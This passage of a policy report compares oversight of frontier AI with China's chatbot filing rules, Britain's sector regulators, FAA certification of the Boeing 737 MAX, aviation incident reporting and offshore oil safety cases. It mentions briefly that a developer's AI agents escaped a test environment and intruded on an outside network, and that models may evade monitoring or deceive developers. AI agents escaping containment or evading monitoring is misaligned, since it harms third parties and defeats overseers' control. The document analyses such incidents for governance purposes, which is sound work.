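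Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. This is a good point about weapons, because the most relevant knowledge is often classified. The agency would review a model's potential for serious cyberattacks and for help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. But a review only before release would miss models that developers don't plan to release, such as the prototype that took part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would also have to assess internal use, so OpenAI's verifier could have examined before the test began how the company isolated its models.

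## China and the United Kingdom: registration before release, and reliance on existing regulators

Since 2023, developers in China have needed official clearance before they release a chatbot to the public, a step the United States is still debating. Chinese officials mainly review a model's outputs and pay less attention to the severe risks that concern lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union. The United Kingdom requires no clearance. In 2024 its government promised a law for frontier developers, but it has not passed one, so the regulators of hospitals, banks and other sectors oversee the use of AI in their own sectors.

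### What a Chinese developer must file

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They cover companies that offer services generating text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion, a category that in practice includes almost any chatbot, must assess the service's security and file details with the government. Mondaq's *当AI成为“陪伴者”* lists the required steps as filing or registering the model, filing the algorithm separately and, in some cases, undergoing an ethics review. A company that trained its own model generally files it, while one that builds an app on a model someone else has filed can use the lighter registration procedure.

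The assessment follows a national standard that was developed from a 2024 technical document. That document listed 31 risks, from content that undermines "core socialist values" to discrimination and unreliable medical information. The developer had to write at least 2,000 test questions. To pass, a model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of questions and refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden ones. It could refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions, including some about China's political system and history, so it could not pass by refusing to discuss politics at all.

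These are performance targets, so a developer can estimate its chances of approval beforehand, but officials make the final judgment. The company applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which reviews the documents and tests the model before the central CAC decides. This "filing" works like a license because the company has to wait for approval. The CAC had approved 302 services by the end of 2024. It publishes the names of approved services but not its reasons for rejecting others, so developers can't learn much from each other's failures.

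Local offices do much of the enforcement. According to IAPP, Shanghai officials found generative AI platforms that had skipped mandatory assessments, and suspended some services pending review. MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025) describes a case in one Chongqing district, where a chatbot's operator lacked a proper content moderation system.

The central CAC also runs national campaigns. In the first phase of its 2026 campaign, officials acted against more than 14,000 AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* lists Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek among the companies involved.

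Chinese regulators often start with light penalties. In April 2026 the CAC found that three ByteDance apps, CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina, had failed to label AI-generated content properly, TechNode (2026) reported. Officials responded with measures that included inquiries, correction orders and warnings, and also penalized the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). This resembles graduated enforcement, except that a Chinese regulator can quickly move from a warning to a suspension.

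### A rule on AI companions in 200 days

China regulates AI largely through short measures that agencies can issue without a legislative vote. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules on AI companions on December 27, 2025, and took comments for about four weeks. It issued the final version with four other government bodies on April 10, 2026, and the rules took effect 200 days after the draft, on July 15. By comparison, the EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

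The agencies narrowed the rules after the consultation. The draft, which Huanqiu published in full, covered any product that imitates a human personality and interacts with people emotionally. The final version covers only "sustained" emotional interaction. Hunton's *China's First Regulatory Framework for Virtual Companions Soon to Take Effect* says the final version excludes customer service, work assistants and education unless they involve this kind of interaction.

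Under the final rules, a provider must remind users after two hours of continuous use how long they have been chatting, and must intervene when someone is in extreme distress. It may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. It must send a safety assessment to the provincial CAC office when it launches a service and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

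The speed left some important terms undefined. In Southern Metropolis Daily's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), the legal scholar Zhang Linghan says the hardest question is when a platform has to step in. The rules set no numerical threshold for what counts as encouraging addiction, or for how upset a user must be before a human takes over.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew features that let people chat with custom characters, which avoided the question of whether the rules covered them. Zhang points out that most work tools fall outside the rules, but a user can turn a tool into a companion, and the platforms host too many characters to check each one. This made it safer to close the whole feature.

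Losing an app is a much bigger threat than the fines, which are too small to explain this caution. IAPP puts the maximum fine at 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if citizens are harmed. After Southern Metropolis Daily reported sexual content on a companion app called EchoMe, a district office in Hangzhou had the app taken down for changes. It was still unavailable in late July, almost two months later.

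The second phase of the national campaign covered impersonation and harm to minors, among other problems. The OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports action against 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps, but gives no figure for fines under the companion rules.

Compliance was patchy a month after the rules took effect. Reporters at 新京报 (the Beijing News) tested eight companion apps for *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026). On six, a user could dismiss the pop-up for minors with one tap. The other two required a name and ID number but no face scan. A student in the last year of middle school used relatives' ID numbers to keep three adult accounts and chatted for at least five hours a day during holidays.

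### What binds Chinese developers on severe risks

A model can pass the content tests and still be able to break into computer systems or deceive its developer. The 2024 technical document lists deception, self-copying, and help with malware or biological weapons as risks for companies to watch for, but it sets no pass mark for any of them. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 covers loss of control and weapons in more detail, but it is only guidance. Seventeen Chinese companies also signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024.

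The 2023 measures don't cover a model that its developer never offers to the public. A Chinese company could therefore train a model, test its hacking ability and use it for internal research without filing anything under the measures. If its agents escaped during a test, as OpenAI's did, officials would have had no warning from the filing system.

Two binding rules come closer to addressing severe risks. In April 2026, ten Chinese government departments issued rules on ethics reviews of AI research. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) say in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that the rules turn abstract principles into procedures officials can check. But a company's own ethics committee usually does the first review, so the developer is again the first to interpret its duties.

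The other is a general cybersecurity rule, in force since November 2025. It requires network operators to report serious incidents to the authorities, often within four hours. The theft of a frontier model's weights would probably qualify even if nobody was injured, unlike under California's SB 53. It is less clear whether a developer would have to report its own agents' attack on someone else's network, since the rule applies mainly to the operator of the attacked network.

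Chinese officials may still ask developers about severe risks. A regulator that can suspend a company's main product can get answers without a specific statute, but outsiders have little way of knowing what it asks or whether it understands the replies. China's planning agency said in July 2026 that work on a comprehensive AI law was speeding up. Such a law could give developers a published standard for severe risks.

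### Why Britain has no frontier AI law

British governments of both main parties have put off regulating developers. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, trace the policy to a preference for regulating how people use AI rather than the technology. The Conservative government wrote in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, that specific rules for the underlying models would be premature. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said later that year that developers shouldn't be "marking their own homework," but asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it didn't yet fully understand.

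Labour won the 2024 election after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models." The new government repeated the promise in its first legislative program but did not commit to a bill in that session. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the government may have feared losing investment, particularly from American companies that can easily go elsewhere. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said these companies were spending more on innovation than the British state and called for "a sense of humility" in dealing with them.

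Existing regulators therefore apply the laws they already enforce to whoever uses AI in their sector. If a bank's AI model treats borrowers unfairly, the Financial Conduct Authority can investigate the bank. The Information Commissioner's Office deals with misuse of personal data, and Ofcom deals with harmful content on many online services. Each regulator interprets the law it enforces through guidance and individual cases, and a company can challenge its decisions before a court or tribunal. The penalties also come from existing law. For example, the Information Commissioner can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, a higher percentage than the EU AI Act's rules for frontier models allow.

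The advantage of this system is that a financial regulator already knows what a fair lending decision looks like. However, the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, found in 2022 that regulators lacked AI expertise and resources and coordinated poorly. Four of them had set up a joint forum in 2020 to share their work, but it gives none of them power over how a developer trains a model. Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired a parliamentary committee on AI, described the policy as "a complete failure to regulate AI development where there is no regulator."

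Britain has been more willing to restrict particular uses. Global Times' *New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions* reports that the government has announced a minimum age of 18 for chatbots that offer sexual or romantic content. This is narrower than China's ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors.

### What the AI Security Institute can learn

The UK government's main source of information about frontier models is the AI Security Institute, which it founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The institute began with £100 million, far more than its American and European counterparts had. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping with biological weapons, and try to get past the models' safeguards. Jack Clark of Anthropic has praised it for moving as fast as a startup once it has access to a model.

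The institute can also compare developers, which no single company can easily do, and tell the government whether safeguards are improving. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, said its experts had bypassed the safeguards of every system they tested. But the time they needed to bypass safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes on one model to more than seven hours on another released six months later.

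Developers give the institute access voluntarily. It can't demand a model, internal records or more time, or delay a release. A company can decide which version to share and whether to mention an unreleased model. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can require access under Article 92, although it has found this slow in practice.

Voluntary commitments have been hard to enforce. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other developers committed to being open about how they manage severe risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its commitment, but no regulator could have fined it for doing so.

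### Should Britain pass one?

Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible regulator that would hold the most advanced developers to broad principles. The summer's intrusions strengthen their case because they began in developers' own tests, where no banking or health regulator could have stepped in. British criminal law covers hacking but is poorly suited to checking beforehand whether a test environment is secure. A statute would also protect the institute's access if a company came under new management or decided that an unfavorable result would hurt sales.

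The case against a statute rests largely on Britain's limited leverage, since the country accounts for only about 3% of the world economy. If a British regulator could delay a model's release by a month, developers might release it elsewhere first. Meta did something similar with its social network Threads, which it launched in Britain in July 2023 but kept out of the EU until December because of uncertainty about EU rules. Chinese developers put up with a demanding review partly because they depend on their home market, and American developers don't depend on the British market in the same way.

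A second worry is that developers such as Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would move their researchers abroad. Whether they had reason to would depend on how Parliament wrote the law. A duty on anyone training a frontier model in Britain would give DeepMind a reason to train its models elsewhere, but moving its researchers would not exempt it from a duty on anyone selling a frontier model to British users.

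The cost would also be modest if Britain accepted the safety frameworks that developers already write for California and the EU. A law that required only those documents would add little, since anyone can already read the public versions. A law would probably add most by giving the institute the power to test any frontier model on sale in Britain and to ask about serious incidents during development. Developers might share less freely once they had to cooperate, so the institute could continue to rely on voluntary access and use its power only if that stopped working.

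### A hospital chatbot that gives dangerous advice

Suppose a public hospital buys a chatbot for recently discharged patients. A small software company built it on a frontier developer's model. A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee, and the chatbot says yes. The combination can cause serious bleeding, and the patient ends up in intensive care.

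| | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Pays compensation if it was at fault; health authorities can penalize it | Pays compensation if it was negligent; in England, the Care Quality Commission can act against it |
| Software company | Answers to the CAC for the public service it provides | Answers to the medical devices regulator if the chatbot counts as a device |
| Frontier developer | Answers to the CAC for its filed model; liable to the patient if at fault | No AI regulator; the patient can try to sue |

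In both countries the patient would probably seek compensation from the hospital first. Under China's Civil Code, a hospital must pay for harm that it or its staff cause through fault in treating a patient. China's 2022 rules on online medicine forbid AI software from replacing doctors in treating patients. If the chatbot's answer amounted to treatment, the hospital probably broke those rules, and a court can then presume fault. A British court would ask whether the hospital took reasonable care, for example by testing the chatbot on common drug interactions and telling patients to check with a pharmacist. NHS standards in England also require the hospital and its supplier to assess the clinical risks of such software before using it.

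The countries differ more over the software company. In Britain, software intended to advise individual patients on treatment is likely to be a medical device, so the company would have to meet safety requirements before selling it and report serious incidents afterward. The regulator could order the chatbot off the market. China's 2021 guidance on medical software applies to programs that process data from medical devices, such as scans, so a chatbot that works only from what patients type probably falls outside it. The company would still have had to register the service with the CAC, whose tests are much less specific to medicine.

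The frontier developer is the hardest party for the patient to hold liable. In a case reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court treated a chatbot as a service, not a product. The user therefore had to prove that the developer was at fault, and lost, partly because the developer had warned users about errors. A British patient would have similar difficulty proving negligence. Britain's strict liability law for defective products wouldn't require the patient to prove carelessness, but it is uncertain whether that law covers software delivered over the internet. The developer could also argue that it never offered its model for medical use.

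Other hospitals may be using the same model as this chatbot. In China, the CAC could require the developer to correct the model, since the 2023 measures require providers to make their output more accurate and reliable. The British medical devices regulator could remove this one chatbot, but it couldn't order the developer to fix the model. If a pharmacy's general-purpose assistant gave the same answer the next day, a different regulator might have to start the process again.

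## Aviation: certification work delegated to the manufacturer

Frontier AI laws leave much of the checking to developers, partly because officials lack the expertise to do it. US aviation regulators made the same choice decades ago, but under a far more precise standard. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every airliner design before it carries passengers, but it lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the certification work. Airline travel became extremely safe under this system, but the FAA also used it to approve the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

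### A target of one in a billion

An airliner needs three kinds of approval. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers manufacturing, and an airworthiness certificate covers each finished aircraft.

To get a type certificate, the manufacturer works out how each system could fail and rates how bad the effects would be. The worse the effects, the rarer the failure has to be. A failure that would prevent safe flight and landing is "catastrophic" and must be "extremely improbable." In its guidance, the FAA interprets "extremely improbable" as no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

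Regulators derived this number from past accidents. Older airliners had a serious accident about once in a million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

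Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose a sensor gives a badly wrong reading once in 200,000 hours. If failures are independent, two such sensors would both be wrong in the same hour once in 40 billion hours.

| Rating of the effect | Most frequent failure allowed | One sensor | Two sensors that the software compares |
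|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Once in 100,000 hours | Passes | Passes |
| Hazardous | Once in 10 million hours | Fails | Passes |
| Catastrophic | Once in a billion hours | Fails | Passes |

The rating therefore largely decides how much protection the design needs.

The FAA also recognizes industry standards as acceptable ways to meet its rules. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes two of them. ARP 4754 is a method for determining how critical each aircraft function is and how often it may fail. DO-178 sets out how to develop the software so that engineers can trace every step. A manufacturer can propose another method but must persuade the FAA that it works.

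### Why the FAA delegates

Federal law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private parties. At Boeing, a unit of employees checks on the FAA's behalf that designs and aircraft meet the rules. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to review the plane's certification. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes delegation as common practice around the world because it gives regulators a pool of expertise. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. Delegation lets an office that small concentrate on the riskiest parts of a design, but only if its staff can identify them.

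The employees who do this work answer to both the manufacturer and the regulator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, cites internal surveys in which 39% of Boeing's representatives perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. The review panel also heard of undue pressure, but concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator is sufficiently involved.

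### The software on the 737 MAX

Boeing developed the MAX under pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. Boeing put larger engines on a design that the FAA had first certified in 1967, and their size and position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, the company added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

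According to the National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major," two levels below catastrophic. A single sensor could meet the target for that rating. Boeing also did not classify MCAS as a safety-critical system, a designation that would have attracted more FAA scrutiny, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

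The rating depended on pilots reacting quickly, and federal guidelines assumed they would respond within four seconds. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic." Boeing did not report this to the FAA, and no rule required it to.

The FAA knew that MCAS existed but did not understand how Boeing had changed it. Boeing originally designed it for high-speed turns, then extended it to low-speed flight and made it much more aggressive. The review panel found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments to reflect these changes. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing function to avoid tougher certification and extra pilot training, and one of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed to the plan. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside the company about faulty sensor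 data and repeated MCAS activation, but did not pass them on to the FAA. Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of it.

On October 28, 2018, a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air MAX gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, recognized the problem and told the crew how to cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. They landed safely, but the captain did not record in the maintenance log that they had cut the power. The next day, with a new crew flying the same aircraft, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

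The FAA issued emergency instructions for pilots but let the MAX keep flying. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. On March 10, 2019, false readings triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed and killed all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had acted.

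### Which part of the model failed

The numerical target was sound, and a single sensor would have fallen far short of it if Boeing had rated an unintended activation as catastrophic. The main failure was in how Boeing interpreted the standard. It had a schedule to keep, and it judged the danger of a malfunction using an untested assumption about pilots.

The standard also had gaps. A new version of an old aircraft had to meet current rules mainly in the parts that changed or that the changes affected. The review panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this procedure, but that the procedure did not adequately address the cumulative effect of many changes. The panel also judged the guidance on pilots' reaction times out of date.

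It is harder to say whether the MAX complied with the rules. In a 2020 fact sheet, the House Transportation Committee said that relying on one sensor contradicted an FAA requirement. In its final report, the committee noted that Boeing and the FAA considered the certification compliant, and argued that the rules need repair if a compliant aircraft can crash twice. The review panel found Boeing's documents so fragmented that it could not easily tell whether the company had fully demonstrated compliance. That alone should have worried the FAA, because a regulator should not accept an argument for an aircraft's safety that it can't follow.

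Levy and Perl write that no commercial airliner has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. Their claim is true of the Boeing 737 MAX only in a narrow sense. MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do, but the design was dangerous, and careful programming could not correct it.

The FAA had enforcement powers and could have refused the certificate, but it knew too little to see that it should. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed established processes, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing was penalized later, in January 2021, when it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines.

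The House committee blamed regulatory capture. It found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts at Boeing's request, and cited a draft survey in which 49% of responding FAA staff believed the agency would not address safety concerns. Democratic staff wrote the report, but a Republican-led inquiry by the Senate Commerce Committee also found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times. The FAA ran these tests after the crashes, while deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

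This is strong evidence of capture, but capture does not fully explain why the FAA approved MCAS. The best-known cases of overruled experts concerned rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the Boeing 787. On MCAS, the FAA's experts mostly did not know enough to object. Hiring more experts would help with that lack of knowledge but would do little about managers who side with the company.

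### Tighter control, gradually relaxed

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that operate safety-critical functions without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates the checking of a new critical feature, it must review the underlying assumptions about how pilots will behave. The law also gave the FAA a say over which Boeing employees may represent it, banned supervisors from interfering with them, and strengthened protections for whistleblowers. Two months later, the inspector general still found that "much work remains" (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*).

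The next serious failure began in the factory. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a nearly new MAX soon after takeoff. Nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts were missing because Boeing workers had removed the panel for a repair and not secured it again. The 2020 reforms mostly dealt with how designs are approved, so they did little to prevent a mistake like this.

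The FAA then limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month. Before the crashes, Boeing had briefly built more than 50, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. The FAA allowed 42 a month in October 2025 and 47 in May 2026, each time after reviewing the production lines. Boeing was still struggling to stabilize output at 47 in October and now plans to reach 52 in the second half of 2027, according to Centre for Aviation's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026). A new production line must also pass an FAA audit before Boeing can deliver aircraft from it, Johnsson and Ostrower reported in November in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (2026).

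The FAA's cap on Boeing's production is a good example of the intermediate penalties that graduated enforcement needs. It cost Boeing revenue every month, but airlines could keep flying the aircraft they already had. The FAA could relax the cap in small steps as the evidence improved.

The FAA has returned some delegated authority in the same way. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternating weeks for some aircraft. The FAA (2026) reviewed eight months of data and found that production quality was comparable whichever of them issued the certificates. It let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft on July 20, 2026. Boeing's wider authorization to act for the FAA runs for three years from May 2025.

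Alternating weeks let the FAA compare Boeing's work directly with its own, which regulators can seldom do. But Boeing's staff knew about the comparison, and Airways points out that the decision covers individual aircraft, not designs. The comparison doesn't show that Boeing's employees would now challenge their managers over a new system like MCAS.

### Reports in exchange for protection

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots had not received the warning.

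The FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to collect reports of such near misses. NASA has run it since 1976, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the FAA, which could suspend their licenses. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send in confidential reports, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites the system as a model for AI.

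Someone who reports also gets limited protection. The FAA can still find that the person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a license if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the past five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

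NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names included, so the protection covers only honest mistakes that did not lead to an accident. Those are the mistakes the FAA would otherwise be least likely to hear about.

EU law has both mandatory and voluntary reporting, with similar protection except in cases of willful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a study of incident reporting for AI agents, argues that this shows the law can require reports without punishing the people who make them.

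Rowan Powel, who manages safety data at the EU's aviation regulator, calls occurrence reporting "enormously effective" and part of the reason that far fewer people die in air accidents than in the 1970s (Powel, in *AI and Data 4 Safety*). Nobody can say how much reporting contributed, because aircraft and training also improved over that period. The Lion Air case shows how much one report can matter, since the crew who survived on October 28 knew how to stop the dive and the next day's crew did not.

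Several authors want to adapt the idea to AI. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that confidentiality would make companies less afraid that reporting will damage their reputation. Ansari endorses separating reports from liability and making investigators independent of both the companies and the regulator. Ansari warns that otherwise companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicize them. New York and Illinois could add such protection to the reports they will soon require.

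The main difficulty is deciding whom to protect. Aviation protects individuals. An engineer who accidentally leaves a test network connected to the internet is much like a pilot who misreads an instruction, but a developer that ignored repeated escapes is not. If California had promised not to use developers' reports against them, it might have lost some of the evidence in its lawsuit against OpenAI. A reasonable compromise would waive the penalty for a promptly reported mistake but not for recklessness, concealment or failure to fix the cause.

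A voluntary system that accepts any safety concern could also supplement the state laws, which define incidents narrowly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that new capabilities can appear after a model's release and create kinds of incident nobody anticipated.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI regulators face almost the same shortage of expertise as the FAA. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that overseers without independent technical knowledge can become "rubber stamps," and concludes that auditors must be independent third parties, similar to the FRONTIER Act's private verifiers. The MAX case supports the warning more than the recommendation, because an outside auditor that received only what Boeing gave the FAA would probably have missed MCAS too. Access to internal tests and staff therefore matters at least as much as independence.

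AI regulators also depend on what companies disclose. Boeing's simulator result resembles an AI developer's internal finding that its model can evade monitoring. If the law doesn't require the developer to share such a finding, officials may learn of it only after an accident.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) draws a different lesson from the MAX, which it treats as a failure to check how parts work together. It finds that AI lacks aerospace's dedicated audits of these interactions. The Hugging Face intrusion fits this description. Capable models, reduced safeguards and a leaky test environment combined to cause it, so an evaluator who examined only the models would not have found the leak.

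Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, see FAA certification as one template for government approval of frontier models, approval that could cover training as well as release. They argue that governments usually act only after a disaster, which may be too late with AI. But FAA certification of the 737 MAX, a revision of a 50-year-old design, took nearly five years, while AI developers replace their best models within months.

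Regulators also agree much more about what to measure in aviation than in AI. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, call the analogy imperfect because AI capabilities change quickly and people disagree more about how to measure them than about airworthiness standards. Levy and Perl cite findings that trivial changes in wording made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. Engineers can calculate an aircraft's risk from decades of data on parts such as sensors and pumps, but a neural network has no comparable parts with known failure rates.

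Levy and Perl propose that a public authority choose an acceptable failure rate and the conditions in which it applies. A statistical test would then estimate an upper limit on the system's actual failure rate. They demonstrate the method on an automatic braking system and exclude deliberate attacks.

The exclusion matters a great deal for frontier models. If a regulator wanted 95% confidence that a model gives dangerous help in fewer than one in a million conversations, the model would have to get through about three million test conversations without a failure. A developer could easily automate this, but the result would hold only for conversations like those in the test. A sensor fault isn't timed to do the most damage, but someone trying to build a weapon will keep rewording the request until the model helps.

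## Offshore oil and nuclear power: operators must argue that they are safe

Aviation regulators can set a numerical target because engineers know how often sensors and pumps fail. British offshore oil regulators rely more on operators' arguments. Since the 1990s, the operator of every oil and gas platform in British waters has had to write a safety case and persuade the regulator to accept it. Several proposals for frontier AI borrow this idea.

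### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On July 6, 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, a platform that Occidental ran in the North Sea. A maintenance crew had taken a safety valve off a pump, and the night shift started the pump without knowing. The fires that followed destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. Many died in the living quarters, where nobody told them to escape any way they could.

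Government inspectors had visited the platform the previous month. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, called their inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety." Staffing was part of the problem. In a debate recorded by Hansard (1990), the opposition's Frank Dobson said that the Department of Energy had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations at the time of the disaster. The minister replied that the number of inspectors had doubled since 1980, to 60, and that the department had raised their pay by 23% to attract more.

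Cullen doubted that more inspections of the same kind would have been enough. Inspectors looked at a sample of what was on the platform, while the underlying failures were in communication and management. Occidental's permit system, which controlled maintenance work, had already broken down in an earlier accident. The government prosecuted the company and a court fined it, but Dobson said Occidental didn't change its arrangements. The company also hadn't systematically assessed its hazards. Energy Voice quotes Cullen calling this "a dangerously superficial approach."

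Cullen made 106 recommendations in November 1990, and the government accepted them all. Goals would replace most of the detailed rules. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, would take over from the Department of Energy. Each operator would have to show in a "safety case" that it had identified its major hazards, that its management could control them, and that workers had a refuge and a way off the platform. From the end of November 1995, it was illegal to operate without a safety case that HSE had accepted.

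Some companies objected to the need for acceptance, because chemical plants on land only had to send HSE a report. Barrell, who ran HSE's offshore division, pointed out in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that the onshore reports only had to give information, while an offshore operator had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate. It would make little sense for HSE to demand a demonstration and then not say whether it had succeeded. California's SB 53 is closer to the onshore system, since developers describe their approach but don't need anyone to accept it.

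Getting safety cases accepted takes a lot of work. HSE's offshore division grew from about 100 staff to 226 in its first year and aimed for 400. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that by March 1995 the division had raised 13 problems that operators had to fix before acceptance and another 575 that might have prevented it. Operators responded with changes such as new equipment and better fire protection for escape routes.

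### As low as reasonably practicable

A safety case must show that the operator has reduced risks to a level "as low as is reasonably practicable." The meaning of this phrase comes largely from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), the mine owner had an absolute duty to make such roads secure, and could escape liability only by proving that doing so was not reasonably practicable.

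Lord Justice Asquith said the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner could leave out a precaution only if that burden was in "gross disproportion" to the risk. A company must therefore take a precaution even if the burden somewhat outweighs the benefit, unless it can prove that the disproportion is gross. HSE adds in its guidance to inspectors that whether a particular business can afford the precaution is irrelevant.

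Suppose a platform has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 50 people. New fire protection would halve that chance for the 20 years the platform has left. The expected number of deaths it would prevent is:

1/1,000 × 1/2 × 50 × 20 = 0.5

If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £1 million. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* now gives a slightly higher official value, £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. The most the operator would have to spend depends on what multiple of the benefit counts as grossly disproportionate.

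| Disproportion factor | Limit at £2 million per death | Limit at the official value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 million | £1.1 million |
| 3 | £3 million | £3.4 million |
| 10 | £10 million | £11.3 million |

HSE has no formula for choosing the factor. One rule of thumb, which it traces to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant, is a factor of up to 3 for workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* calls a factor above 10 "unlikely." Everyone on the platform is a worker, which suggests a factor of 3, but HSE also wants the factor to reflect the chance of many people dying at once. An operator and an inspector could therefore disagree in good faith about fire protection that costs £6 million.

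The checklist also warns that estimates of rare accidents may be wrong by a factor of three or more. If the true chance of this accident were 3 in 1,000, every limit in the table would triple. An operator that wants to reject the fire protection has to show that its conclusion would still hold despite such errors.

A calculation of this kind also cannot justify a risk that is intolerable to begin with. HSE's 2001 guidance, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year. By that standard, the platform in the example would be too dangerous even with the new fire protection, and the operator would have to do more regardless of the calculation's result.

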